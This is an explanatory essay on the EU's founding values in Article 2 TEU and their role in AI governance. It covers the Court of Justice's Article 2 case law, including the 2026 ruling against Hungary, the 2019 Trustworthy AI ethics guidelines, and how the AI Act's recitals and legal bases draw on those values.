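# The EU's founding values (Article 2 TEU) as the basis of its AI regulation

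## What Article 2 says and the legal force it has

The Treaty on European Union (TEU) is one of the EU's two main treaties. Article 2 lists the Union's six founding values: democracy, the rule of law, freedom, equality, human dignity and respect for human rights, which include the rights of minorities. A second sentence adds that the member states share these values in a society where pluralism, non-discrimination, tolerance, justice, solidarity and equality between women and men prevail. The article consists of only these two sentences and contains no definitions.

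An EU expert group appealed to values of this kind in its 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, and the EU legislature did so in the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The weight of such an appeal depends partly on the legal force of Article 2. Until April 2026, it was unsettled whether the EU could take a government to court for breaching Article 2 itself.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (the Charter) partly overlaps with Article 2. It sets out some fifty individual rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination, in more exact wording. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, a restriction that Article 2 does not have.

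Article 7 TEU provides a political penalty for breaches of the values. If the other governments agree unanimously that a member state is in serious and persistent breach, the Council, where national ministers sit, can suspend some of that state's rights, including its voting rights. Unanimity is hard to get. In *Heavy Artillery, Light Reasoning* (2026), an essay on the constitutional-law blog Verfassungsblog, Lena Kaiser cites the proceedings against Hungary and Poland as proof of how easily politics can block the procedure. An infringement action goes through the courts instead. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sues a member state for breaking EU law, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decides the case. The Court took eight years to get from its first serious use of Article 2 to an infringement ruling on Article 2 itself.

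### From judges' pay to the EU budget

The case law began with a dispute about judges' salaries. From October 2014 the Portuguese legislature cut the pay of many public employees and office holders, including the judges of the Tribunal de Contas, the national audit court. A judges' association argued that the cuts endangered judicial independence, but it lost the case. The cuts were temporary and applied to a large part of the public administration, according to the Court of Justice's press release on the case, *The salary reductions applied to the judges of the Tribunal de Contas* (2018).

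The Court's reasoning in *Associação Sindical dos Juízes Portugueses v Tribunal de Contas* (2018) had an influence beyond the result of the case. The Court treated Article 19 TEU as the concrete form of one Article 2 value, the rule of law. Article 19 obliges member states to provide effective legal remedies in the fields that EU law covers, and a remedy is hardly effective if the judge is not independent. Lawyers say that Article 19 "concretises" the value, meaning that the duty comes from Article 19 and the value explains why the duty exists. Bonelli and Claes, in *Judicial serendipity*, expected the case to matter most in Poland and perhaps in Hungary. They were right about Poland. Armin von Bogdandy and Luke Dimitrios Spieker, in Verfassungsblog's *The Red Lines of European Society* (2026), describe how the Court built up a dense body of decisions by using the same technique against the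 Polish government's overhaul of its judiciary.

A regulation of December 2020 allows the EU to suspend, reduce or restrict a member state's funds if breaches of the rule of law there endanger the EU budget. Hungary and Poland each challenged the regulation and asked for its annulment. The Court of Justice (2022) rejected both challenges, stating that Article 2 is "not merely a statement of policy guidelines or intentions" and that its values are part of the Union's identity as a common legal order.

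The same sentence of the 2022 judgments also described the values as "given concrete expression in principles containing legally binding obligations". Ćapeta (2025), in *Opinion of Advocate General Ćapeta*, set out two readings of those words. (An Advocate General advises the Court before the judges decide.) The Commission took them to mean that Article 2 itself imposes obligations. Hungary argued that the obligations arise only from the more specific principles, so nobody could breach Article 2 without first breaching one of those principles.

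The 2022 judgments also left the values unequally developed. The Court drew on Article 19, several Charter articles and outside standards to spell out what the rule of law requires, but it covered dignity, freedom and equality in two sentences citing a handful of Charter and Treaty articles. European Law Blog's *One fattened, six starved?* (2022) warns against reading those sentences as full definitions, because the definition of human dignity would then omit the Charter's own article on dignity. The French text supports this warning, since its verb is closer to "clarify" than to "define". On either reading, the Court had by then developed the rule of law in much more detail than freedom or dignity.

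### Commission v Hungary

On 15 June 2021 the Hungarian parliament passed Law LXXIX of 2021. It began as a bill on tougher measures against paedophile offenders, but five days before the vote a parliamentary committee proposed amendments on homosexuality and gender identity. These banned or restricted minors' access to content that portrays or promotes homosexuality, gender reassignment or a gender identity other than the sex assigned at birth. They applied to advertising, television, child protection and schools. Broadcasters could show a programme with such content as a defining element only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Hungarian law already protected minors from pornography, so Ćapeta concluded that the amendments could only be aimed at depictions of the ordinary lives of gay and transgender people.

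The Commission sued in December 2022, supported by sixteen member states and the European Parliament. The Court heard the case as a full court, which it does only for cases of exceptional importance, and gave judgment on 21 April 2026. *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable* (Río Santos, 2026) remarks that the ruling looks at first glance like an ordinary internal-market case, and the judges did begin with internal-market law.

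A law that limits what broadcasters and advertisers may offer restricts the freedom to provide services, which the Treaties and three EU directives protect. Member states may restrict services to protect children, and they have some latitude in deciding which content harms minors because no EU-wide rule settles that. But they must comply with the Charter when they do so, and the Hungarian law did not. According to the Court of Justice's press release *Values of the European Union* (2026), the law assumed that any portrayal of this kind harms children, whatever its content. Koen Lenaerts, the Court's president, gave an example in *Landmark Decisions of the Court of Justice* (2026), a lecture that expressed personal views. He described a cookery programme in which a chef bakes a wedding cake for a same-sex couple, a scene nobody would call harmful if the couple were a man and a woman.

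The market rules on services also allowed the Court to apply the Charter, which binds Hungary only where Hungary implements EU law. Lucia Serena Rossi, a law professor who sat on the Court from 2018 to 2024, calls the resulting sequence a crescendo in *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026), a paper for the Swedish research institute SIEPS.

The Court found that the law breached the Charter rights to non-discrimination, private life and free expression. It considered that the law undermined the essence of these rights, and an interference that does so cannot be justified. It also found a breach of Article 1, on human dignity, for the first time. The law treated a group of people as a threat to society because of who they are, and so pushed them towards what the judges called social "invisibility".

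Only then did the Court turn to Article 2. It first had to show that the article binds member states at all, and it relied on three things:

- By its wording, Article 2 marks out values that the member states undertake to respect.
- It stands in the body of the treaty as well as in the preamble, and Article 49 TEU makes respect for the values a condition of joining the Union.
- The drafters of the abandoned European constitution, from which the present wording comes, wanted states to be able to discern obligations backed by sanctions.

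The Court's general task is to see that the law is observed, so it concluded that it could enforce Article 2 unless the Treaties provided otherwise. Article 7 did not prevent this, because it serves different aims and has different consequences.

A member state is in breach of Article 2, the Court decided, only if it violates at least one of the values in a "manifest and particularly serious" way. *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reproduces the key paragraph (De Groot, 2026). Several breaches of Charter rights may indicate such a breach, but they do not prove it. The Court reasoned that a lower threshold would make the limits on the Charter's scope pointless. If every violation of a Charter right also violated Article 2, the Commission could use Article 2 to enforce Charter rights in areas where the Charter does not apply.

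The Court held that the Hungarian law passed the threshold, and gave its reasons in four of the judgment's 621 paragraphs. It found that the amendments formed a coordinated series of discriminatory measures. They stigmatised people solely for their sexual orientation or gender identity, and the law's title could encourage hatred of those people by linking them with convicted paedophiles. The Court concluded that the law breached the values of dignity, equality and respect for human rights. It rejected Hungary's argument based on national identity because, in its view, EU law protects national identity only in forms consistent with Article 2.

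In Rossi's view, a single act of discrimination may breach a directive and the Charter, but only structural rules with massive effects can breach Article 2. She proposes three conditions for such a breach: a clear regression in the protection of the values, violations on a significant scale, and a significant impact on society. The conditions fit the Hungarian facts well, but the Court has not adopted them as a test.

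It is not entirely clear how far the breach stood "in its own right". Ćapeta distinguished a "self-standing" breach, which the Court finds in addition to other breaches of EU law, from an "autonomous" one, which it could find where no other EU rule applies. The Commission asked the Court to find only a self-standing breach. Later commentators, including Rossi, often call the 2026 breach autonomous, but a contributor to Verfassungsblog observes that the Court asked whether the Charter breaches could give rise to a breach of Article 2. That wording counts against treating the finding as independent of the Charter.

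The last part of the judgment concerns a further amendment, which had widened access to the criminal records of people who had committed sexual offences against children. The Court held that the law did not define precisely enough who could see the records or on what conditions. It therefore breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the Charter's right to data protection. The Court did not treat this as a breach of Article 2, which the Commission had pleaded against the five rules on content but not against this amendment. Rossi thinks the breach of data protection law may have been serious enough to affect the value of freedom, though she accepts that such a finding would have gone beyond the Commission's case. The judgment therefore leaves undecided whether a misuse of personal data can ever breach Article 2, which matters for AI systems that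 identify people.

### Whether individuals can rely on Article 2

An EU provision has direct effect if individuals can rely on it before a national court. The 2026 judgment does not decide whether Article 2 has direct effect. Ćapeta had noted that the case did not raise the question, and von Bogdandy and Spieker list it among those still open.

Rossi infers that Article 2 does not have direct effect. She starts from another recent case, *Orbán v 24.hu*, in which the relevant EU legislation did not apply because of the dates involved. The Court held that a national court could not apply the Charter's article on free expression merely by pointing to the values in Article 2. If Article 2 had direct effect, Rossi reasons, it would itself be a rule of EU law that could make the Charter apply, and the Court has denied that it can. She adds that some of the values, such as freedom, lack the clarity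 and precision that direct effect requires.

The point about precision seems the stronger of the two, because it is hard to see how a national judge could apply "freedom" to a private claim when the Court has never spelled out its legal content. Even if Article 2 does not extend the reach of the Charter, *Orbán* does not settle whether a person may invoke it in a dispute that EU law already governs. Rossi still sees a use for Article 2 in national litigation, as an aid to interpreting other EU law or together with a provision that does have direct effect, such as Article 19.

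### Enforceable law and its critics

Von Bogdandy and Spieker read the judgment as confirming that the values are law and that courts can enforce them as red lines. They argue that people can reasonably disagree about how to balance press freedom against privacy, whereas Article 2 marks what is beyond dispute. A finding that a country has breached Article 2 may also help the EU justify other measures, such as freezing funds. They admit that the standards under Article 2 remain thin, but they approve of this because they think the article should set outer limits for national legal systems without prescribing how to organise them.

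Martijn van den Brink criticises the legal reasoning in *A Constitutional Court without a Constitutional Compass* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). He considers it beyond doubt that Article 2 binds the member states, and says the question was whether the Court could enforce it outside the procedures that the Treaties provide for doing so. He argues that Article 2's place in the body of the treaty does not show that the Court could, because Article 3 TEU is also there and the Court's own case law bars anyone from relying on it in court. Van den Brink also objects to the use of the drafting notes, which belong to a constitution that never entered into force. The notes justify the list of values by reference to Article 7, which if anything suggests that Article 7 was meant to be the only remedy.

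Kaiser answers that notes to a failed treaty cannot rule out a second remedy, and that the governments could have explicitly made Article 7 exclusive if they had wanted to. That is a fair reply, but it also means the same notes can do little to support the Court's own conclusion.

The two sides disagree less about vagueness than the titles of their essays suggest. Kaiser defends the Court's power to hear the case but complains that it gave no criteria for "manifest" or "particularly serious". Van den Brink finds two incompatible standards in the judgment. One forbids a member state to reduce its protection of the values after joining the EU, while the other covers only manifest and particularly serious breaches. A modest reduction in protection would violate the first standard but fall well below the threshold of the second. Ćapeta had argued that a court does not have to work out the full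 content of each value if it asks only whether a state has crossed a red line. This partial solution works well for a law as extreme as Hungary's but helps little with a measure that some people consider a grave wrong and others a reasonable precaution.

Verfassungsblog's *A Hierarchy of Harms* (2026) criticises the threshold from the other direction. It accepts the result but objects that a test of manifest and serious breaches favours visible harms over the dignity of each individual.

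The doubts about competence arise because the Union has only the powers that the member states have given it, while Article 2 is not confined to any field. Von Bogdandy and Spieker acknowledge that police, assembly and electoral law, long thought to be national matters, may now have to meet European standards. The Court answers these doubts with the high threshold. Kaiser adds that limits designed for lawmakers do not apply unchanged to a court, which cannot legislate and decides only the disputes brought to it. Neither point settles what happens when no other EU rule applies. Rossi can imagine an action in an extreme case, such as a coup or the suspension of elections, and would then combine Article 2 with Article 49. The Court has not yet faced such a case.

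Van den Brink's strongest objection is that the Commission did not need Article 2 to show that the Hungarian law was illegal. The services rules and the Charter had already established that.

### A test for guidance

A value can be legally binding and still be of little use in choosing between rival rules. One way to test how much it contributes is to take a question to which people have seriously proposed different answers and set aside every rule more specific than the value. The value may then settle the question, rule out some of the answers, or leave them all open. It gives determinate guidance if it rules out at least one of them.

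In *Commission v Hungary*, Hungary argued that a state may shield minors from every portrayal of gay and transgender people. The Court held that the Article 2 values of dignity, equality and human rights rule this out. But the judges reached Article 2 only after finding discrimination under Article 21 of the Charter and a violation of dignity under Article 1, and they built on both findings. Nobody knows whether they would have reached the same conclusion from the values alone. The Court left each member state to decide, within the limits of the Charter, which programmes are unsuitable for children. It relied on the GDPR and the Charter's article on data protection, not Article 2, to decide who may look up a criminal record.

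## The 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI: from values to seven requirements

Seven years before the Court ruled on Article 2, a group of experts tried to turn similar values into instructions for people who build and use AI. The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI (the Expert Group) in June 2018, with 52 members from companies, universities, trade unions and campaign groups. The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) that December and received more than 500 comments. It presented the final *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) to the Commission on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are voluntary. They define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust (reliable both technically and in its social setting), but deal almost entirely with the last two.

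### From rights to a checklist

The group started from the fundamental rights in the EU Treaties and the Charter. Both the draft and the final guidelines cite Article 2 only in a footnote, beside Article 3 TEU and the Charter. In the draft, the group argued that decades of consensual application had made fundamental rights clear enough to reduce regulatory uncertainty. Article 2 had no comparable record. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, gives another reason in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She recalls that 52 people from very different backgrounds needed common ground, which fundamental rights provided.

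The group picked the five families of rights that it thought most relevant to AI: human dignity; individual freedom; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality, non-discrimination and solidarity; and citizens' rights, such as voting and access to public documents. All except citizens' rights correspond closely to Article 2. The draft's heading on equality repeated the article's phrase "persons belonging to minorities". The final version refers instead to persons at risk of exclusion, a wider group that includes workers and consumers.

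The ethical principles draw much less on the Treaties. The draft had five: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy, justice and explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system reaches its decisions and who is responsible for them. The Expert Group took all five from AI4People, a project that had surveyed existing lists of AI principles, sorted them under four headings from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook of medical ethics, and added explicability as a fifth. Luciano Floridi, the AI4People paper's first author, also sat on the Expert Group.

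So the principles existed before anyone derived them from EU rights. A footnote in the final guidelines pairs autonomy with the Charter's articles on dignity and liberty, prevention of harm with physical and mental integrity, fairness with non-discrimination and solidarity, and explicability with the right to a remedy in court. These links are plausible, but a different set of principles could have been linked to the Charter just as plausibly.

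The group itself changed the set within four months. It renamed non-maleficence "prevention of harm" and justice "fairness", and it dropped beneficence, which Smuha lists among the points members disputed most, leaving respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The principles no longer required developers to do good, although part of that idea reappeared in the requirements. The founding values did not change between December and April, so they cannot be the reason for the revision.

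From the four principles the group derived seven requirements, which the European Commission summarises roughly as follows:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system or step in.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is secure, accurate and reproducible, and has a fallback plan.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the operator protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it.
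- **Transparency:** others can trace and explain decisions, and people know when they are dealing with an AI system.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** the system benefits all human beings, including future generations, and is sustainable.
- **Accountability:** auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

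The draft guidelines had ten requirements. The final version reduced these to six by combining robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, design for all with non-discrimination, and human oversight with respect for autonomy. It then added societal and environmental well-being as a separate, seventh requirement. Article 2 does not mention the environment. The draft had covered it under other headings, including the principles of doing good and avoiding harm and the requirement of safety.

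The last step is an assessment list of questions for development teams. The draft includes questions about, for example, who is accountable if things go wrong and whether a self-learning system has a stop button. Such questions come more from engineering and management experience than from any founding value. The group was unsure of its list and asked the Commission for a trial, and organisations tested the questions until 1 December 2019. The revised version, a self-assessment checklist with a web-based prototype, appeared in July 2020.

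### Human dignity along the chain

The draft's worked example of the derivation begins with dignity, the idea that every person has value simply by being human. People should therefore be free to make choices about their own lives, which gives the principle of autonomy. Free choice requires information, so the example ends with informed consent. The draft confusingly calls informed consent a "value", whereas in Article 2 the values come at the start. The group also admitted that the order is not really linear, because values may precede rights and principles.

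The final guidelines, published in April, describe dignity more vividly than the draft. Where the draft asked developers to treat people as individuals and not merely as data subjects, the final version asks for respect for people as moral subjects, not merely as objects to be "sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". A reader can trace dignity through the principle of autonomy to the requirement of human agency and oversight, and then to questions such as whether a system might interfere with a user's decisions in an unintended way and whether users should know that an algorithm produced a result.

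Each link is reasonable, but the example treats dignity mainly as freedom of choice, and there are other readings. When the Court of Justice found a violation of dignity in 2026, it objected that Hungary had treated a group of people as a threat and pushed them towards invisibility, an objection that had nothing to do with consent. If a film service told its users that its algorithm hides every film with gay characters, and the users agreed to this, it would still be an insult to gay people.

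The guidelines would probably cover such a service under non-discrimination, and they also mention dignity under prevention of harm. But the word "dignity" does not appear in the draft's ten requirements or its assessment questions, so a team working only from that checklist would have had to protect dignity through requirements that don't mention it.

### When principles conflict

The draft offered developers little help when principles conflicted. The group wrote that there was "no set way" to deal with such trade-offs, and suggested returning to the values and rights in the Treaties and the Charter and bringing in an ethics expert. Returning to the values is not much use if both conflicting principles come from them. After several commenters asked for more guidance, the group added a section on trade-offs.

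The final guidelines use predictive policing, software that forecasts where crimes are likely to happen or who may commit them, as their example of a conflict between prevention of harm and autonomy. It may reduce crime, but it can involve surveillance that intrudes on liberty and privacy. The group advised that a system's overall benefits should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals. It asked developers to reason from evidence, document the trade-off, keep it under review and take responsibility for it. It also conceded that practitioners cannot be expected to find the right solution from the principles alone.

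Suppose a company is offered a contract to predict burglaries. It could forecast them by neighbourhood, give each resident a risk score, or turn the contract down. The guidelines require it to justify its choice in writing, which gives an auditor or a journalist something to examine, but they do not rule out any of the three options. Two companies could weigh the same evidence conscientiously and choose differently, because the guidelines give no way to compare burglaries prevented with liberty lost.

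The group did limit trade-offs. In the final text, as quoted by Smuha, certain rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and "cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". If there is no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form".

This could give definite guidance, because it would exclude the personal risk scores if they violated dignity. But it is hard to tell whether they do. The definition of dignity mentions scoring, but it rules out only treating people *merely* as objects to be scored. A strict reading would forbid the credit scoring that banks do every day, while a loose one would permit almost any score that comes with an appeal procedure. In the draft, the group had promised a tailored assessment list for profiling and law enforcement, one of four planned use cases. That list might have settled the question, but Smuha reports that the deadline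 left no time to test the assessment questions on use cases before publication.

### Red lines and "ethics washing"

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, told the journalists Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines* that he and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had the task of defining uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification and AI systems that conceal what they are. According to Metzinger, the industry members then successfully pressed the group to remove the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable". Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, attributed the removal of "red lines" to the head of the lobby group DigitalEurope, who declined to comment.

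The published versions support only part of this account. Neither term occurs in the December draft, so if the group deleted them, it did so before publishing the draft. All four subjects appear there as "critical concerns", with a note that members had not agreed how serious these concerns were. Some of the wording was already mild. For instance, the passage on autonomous weapons also notes that they can reduce collateral damage.

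But the draft did contain one flat prohibition, "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government," which the final version omits. The final version also moved the critical concerns from the opening chapter, on foundations, to a closing section of examples. It did, however, add the passage on absolute rights. Metzinger (2019) noted both developments on his slides for a March panel, writing that no non-negotiable red lines remained but that there could be situations without an acceptable trade-off.

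Metzinger calls this kind of process "ethics washing". According to Times Higher Education, he means that companies organise ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the guidelines as "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also as the best in the world on the subject. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that did not make the final version, shares his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

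Klöver and Fanta counted 26 members from companies or industry associations and four experts in ethics in the group of 52. Smuha replies that the group adopted the text by consensus, so no side could impose its views, and that nobody used the right to write a dissent. This addresses what was added to the guidelines better than what was removed, because a text that needs broad agreement tends to lose whatever a determined faction refuses to sign. Members from outside industry formed such factions too. Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw over a passage on long-term risks such as artificial consciousness, and the final text kept only a hint of it in a footnote.

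### Ethics or human rights law

*Laying down the law on AI*, published by the digital rights organisation Access Now, objects instead to the Expert Group's reliance on ethics. The group had observed that law often lags behind technology and expected ethics to fill the gap. Fanny Hidvegi, herself a member of the group, and her co-author Daniel Leufer want human rights to fill it, because these are well defined and have institutions to enforce them. They warn that people can dismiss a breach of an ethical principle as collateral damage, whereas human rights command respect "in all circumstances". They welcome the guidelines' basis in the Charter, which they think will ease the move to binding rules, and urge the Commission to lay down red lines.

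"In all circumstances" overstates the contrast. The Charter permits proportionate limits on most rights, so a court considering predictive policing would also weigh security against privacy. The advantage of human rights law is that the court has precedents, must reach a decision, and can make the police obey it.

Smuha considers both law and ethics necessary, but neither sufficient alone. The Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and expert groups cannot make binding rules, so in her view critics of the guidelines' voluntary status were blaming the wrong body. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and the guidelines stated that they were not meant to replace or deter regulation. She describes them as a step towards a system of governance. In June 2019 the same expert group published policy recommendations that called on the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns. They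 also proposed considering mandatory audits and prior oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

Later events support Smuha on the main point. The EU passed a binding law, the AI Act, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) lists the guidelines among the texts the Act takes into account. The charge of delay is harder to dismiss. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group interrupted its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines on time. After the Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

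### Legal personality for AI

The June 2019 recommendations also took a position on whether an AI system could be a legal person with its own liabilities, as a company is. The European Parliament had raised the idea in a resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics. It wanted the ethical framework for robots to be based on the values in Article 2 TEU and the Charter, among other principles. It also asked the Commission to explore several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another option was to create, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused.

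The Expert Group advised policymakers against giving AI systems or robots legal personality. It considered the idea inconsistent with human agency, accountability and responsibility. It also warned of moral hazard, since a manufacturer has less reason to make a robot safe if the robot can be held liable in its place.

Parliament asked only for a study of electronic personality, so its position is not the exact opposite of the Expert Group's. But Parliament saw nothing in Article 2 that ruled the option out, while the Expert Group, working from much the same values, rejected it on the more specific ground that human beings must answer for what AI systems do. That requirement alone does not settle the matter, since companies have legal personality and the law can still hold their directors responsible. Much depends on who would provide the robot's funds and whether the manufacturer would remain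 liable alongside it, and Article 2 does not address either point.

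## The AI Act: values in the preamble, rules in the articles

Five years after the guidelines, the EU had binding rules on AI. The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly to companies and public bodies. It bans a short list of practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use in recruitment. It also requires some companies to tell people they are dealing with AI.

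Like other EU laws, the Act opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislature gives its reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but only the articles that follow create duties.

### Where the values appear

The founding values appear in several recitals, not always in the same form:

- **Recital 2** calls for the application of the Act in line with the Union's values, but locates those values in the Charter.
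- **Recital 6** cites Article 2 TEU by name and calls it "vital" that AI and the rules for it develop in accordance with the values there.
- **Recital 7** deals with the rules for high-risk systems. It refers to the Charter, the Union's trade commitments and the 2019 guidelines, but not to Article 2.
- **Recital 27** restates the seven requirements of the guidelines and links them to "the values on which the Union is founded".
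- **Recital 28**, which was recital 15 in the draft, explains the bans. It condemns manipulative, exploitative and social control practices because they contradict dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law, as well as rights in the Charter.

Of these five, only recital 28 uses the values to justify particular rules. But it also cites the Charter rights to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, which might have justified the bans on their own.

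Article 1(1), on the Act's purpose, does not mention Article 2 TEU. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* lists among the Act's aims a high level of protection for Charter rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". This is odd, because the Charter mentions democracy and the rule of law in its preamble but gives nobody a right to either. The European Parliament's 2023 version of the first recital listed them separately from fundamental rights. The word "including" turned them into examples of Charter rights. If a court read that literally, the Act would protect democracy only as far as the Charter does.

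The articles on scope and definitions do not cite Article 2 TEU either, nor do the bans on social scoring and "nudification" apps. The phrase "Union values" does appear in Article 40(3), which requires the people who write technical standards for AI to take account of international standards consistent with those values (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*).

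### The lost Article 4a

Parliament tried to put general principles into the articles. Its amendments of 14 June 2023 included a new Article 4a, which would have required everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six principles, in line with the Charter and the Union's founding values (European Parliament, 2024). The six principles were all of the Expert Group's requirements except accountability.

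The second paragraph of the proposal considerably weakened the first. Makers of high-risk systems would have complied with the principles by meeting the Act's other requirements. For other systems, standards and codes of conduct could have served the same purpose, "without creating new obligations". A company that obeyed the rest of the Act could therefore hardly have broken Article 4a. The third paragraph was stronger because it would have required the European standards organisations to treat the principles as objectives when they wrote standards for high-risk AI.

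The article was dropped during negotiations with the Council. Much of its wording is now in recital 27, where the legislature only encourages standards organisations to take the principles into account "as appropriate". Accountability is back on the list, but it is the only one of the seven principles that the recital does not explain. The Act has had a new Article 4a since July 2026, but it covers the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias.

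So leaving the principles out of the articles removed little that could have bound a company. It mattered more for the standards organisations, which would otherwise have had a duty to work towards the principles.

### Two legal bases

The EU can pass a law only if a Treaty article gives it the power to do so, and Article 2 TEU does not. The legislature based the Act on two provisions of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the EU's other main treaty. Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works better, and Article 16 allows it to make rules to protect personal data.

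Recital 3 bases the AI Act on Article 114 TFEU, except for three sets of restrictions on law enforcement, which rest on Article 16 TFEU. These restrictions cover remote biometric identification, risk assessments of individuals, and biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups by their bodily features. The stated reason for using Article 114 is that member states had begun to consider their own AI rules, and differences between those rules could split the market.

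Parliament's version of the opening recital put trustworthy AI and the protection of people first and the internal market last. It also removed the wording that limited Article 16 to police uses. The final text begins with the internal market again.

Linda Hogan and Marta Lasek-Markey argue in *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) that this order can affect the outcome of a court case. The Court of Justice relies heavily on a law's legal basis and purpose to interpret it. In internal-market law, free movement is the starting point, and the protection of rights is a reason for restricting it. A restriction must be proportionate, so the judges have to weigh a safeguard's benefit to people against its burden on trade and innovation. Hogan and Lasek-Markey make an exception for privacy because of Article 16, but recital 3 makes that exception narrow.

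They compare the situation to *Laval* (2007), a dispute between a Latvian building company and Swedish trade unions. The company relied on its freedom to provide services across borders, and the unions on their right to bargain collectively. The Court acknowledged that the EU had a social purpose as well as an economic one, but ruled against the unions.

The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the unions in *Laval* invoked a right against the rules of the market, whereas the AI Act contains safeguards in its own articles. A court cannot ignore a ban just because it is expensive. The balancing is likely to matter more where the Act uses open words such as "disproportionate", or where a member state wants stricter rules than the Act's, which recital 1 forbids unless the Act explicitly allows them. Hogan and Lasek-Markey note that the Court's more recent labour judgments have favoured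 the market less, and that the Court had not yet decided a case on AI and fundamental rights.

### Reading the Act in the light of Article 2

Hogan and Lasek-Markey's remedy is for the Court to interpret the Act in light of the EU's founding values. Lawyers often keep rights and values apart, because people who disagree about values can still agree on a right, but Hogan and Lasek-Markey want judges to connect the two. Recitals are not binding, but the Court often cites them to establish a law's purpose, and recitals 6 and 28 would allow it to treat the protection of dignity or democracy as part of the Act's purpose. The Court would then give rights more weight against trade and innovation.

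They illustrate this with AI that influences elections. The Act classes systems intended for that purpose as high-risk, but the Charter protects voters only in part. Articles 39 and 40 of the Charter cover elections to the European Parliament and municipal elections, not national ones. These articles also protect each person's own right to vote, and a violation of that right would be very hard to prove if someone manipulated the result through online content.

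Suppose a consultancy runs a chatbot that persuades supporters of one party that their candidate is certain to win a national election, so that they stay at home. The two Charter articles do not apply to national elections, and even in a European election, nobody would have stopped these people from voting. The value of democracy is not limited to certain elections or to cases where people are prevented from voting, so Hogan and Lasek-Markey expect that a challenge to such a system would have to use Article 2 as context for interpreting the law.

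The EU's founding value of democracy could affect how judges apply the Act's ban on manipulative AI. The ban applies only if the manipulation causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, and recital 29 mentions harm to health and financial interests in particular. A voter manipulated into staying at home suffers neither. But "in particular" leaves room for other harms, and recital 5 recognises harm to society. Whether a judge counts the loss of an informed vote as significant harm could therefore depend on whether they think the ban is meant to protect democracy as well as consumers.

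This would help the judge interpret one disputed word. It would not settle where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, since political parties have always exaggerated their chances. It also could not turn the rules for high-risk systems into a ban, because those rules allow the sale of systems that meet them.

Hogan and Lasek-Markey acknowledge that some scholars doubt whether courts can apply the values as norms, and they cite Kusche's article *Possible Harms of Artificial Intelligence and the EU AI Act* (2024) as raising this doubt about AI. The 2026 judgment against Hungary partly answers this doubt, because the Court enforced Article 2 against a member state. But the law in that case was extreme, and the Court had already found breaches of the Charter. It is still unclear whether "democracy" is specific enough to determine how a company may design a chatbot.

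The values can also conflict with one another. In *Competing European Values under the Spotlight of the AI Act*, De Gregorio and Ribera Martínez (2024) point out that free movement and competition have shaped the EU's identity from the beginning. They expect authorities to have to balance competing constitutional interests, which could make enforcement less predictable. Discussing competition law, they also warn that officials may use the label "European values" to get around legal standards and procedural safeguards. This risk seems smaller when a judge uses a value to interpret a defined condition, such as significant harm, than when an authority invokes a value without tying it to such a condition.

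### Who fills in the details

Most companies will never argue about Article 2 in court, but a company that sells recruitment software needs to know how to test it for bias and what result is good enough. The Act leaves much of this to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the Commission requests from the European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. If a company follows such a standard, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

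When Ho-Dac (2023) examined the draft Act in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, it was controversial whether standards should deal with fundamental rights at all. The EU has used standards to regulate products since the 1980s, but mainly to protect health and safety, and Ho-Dac calls the addition of fundamental rights unprecedented in this type of law. Standards are private and voluntary, no parliament debates them, and the Official Journal does not print their full text. Yet the Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

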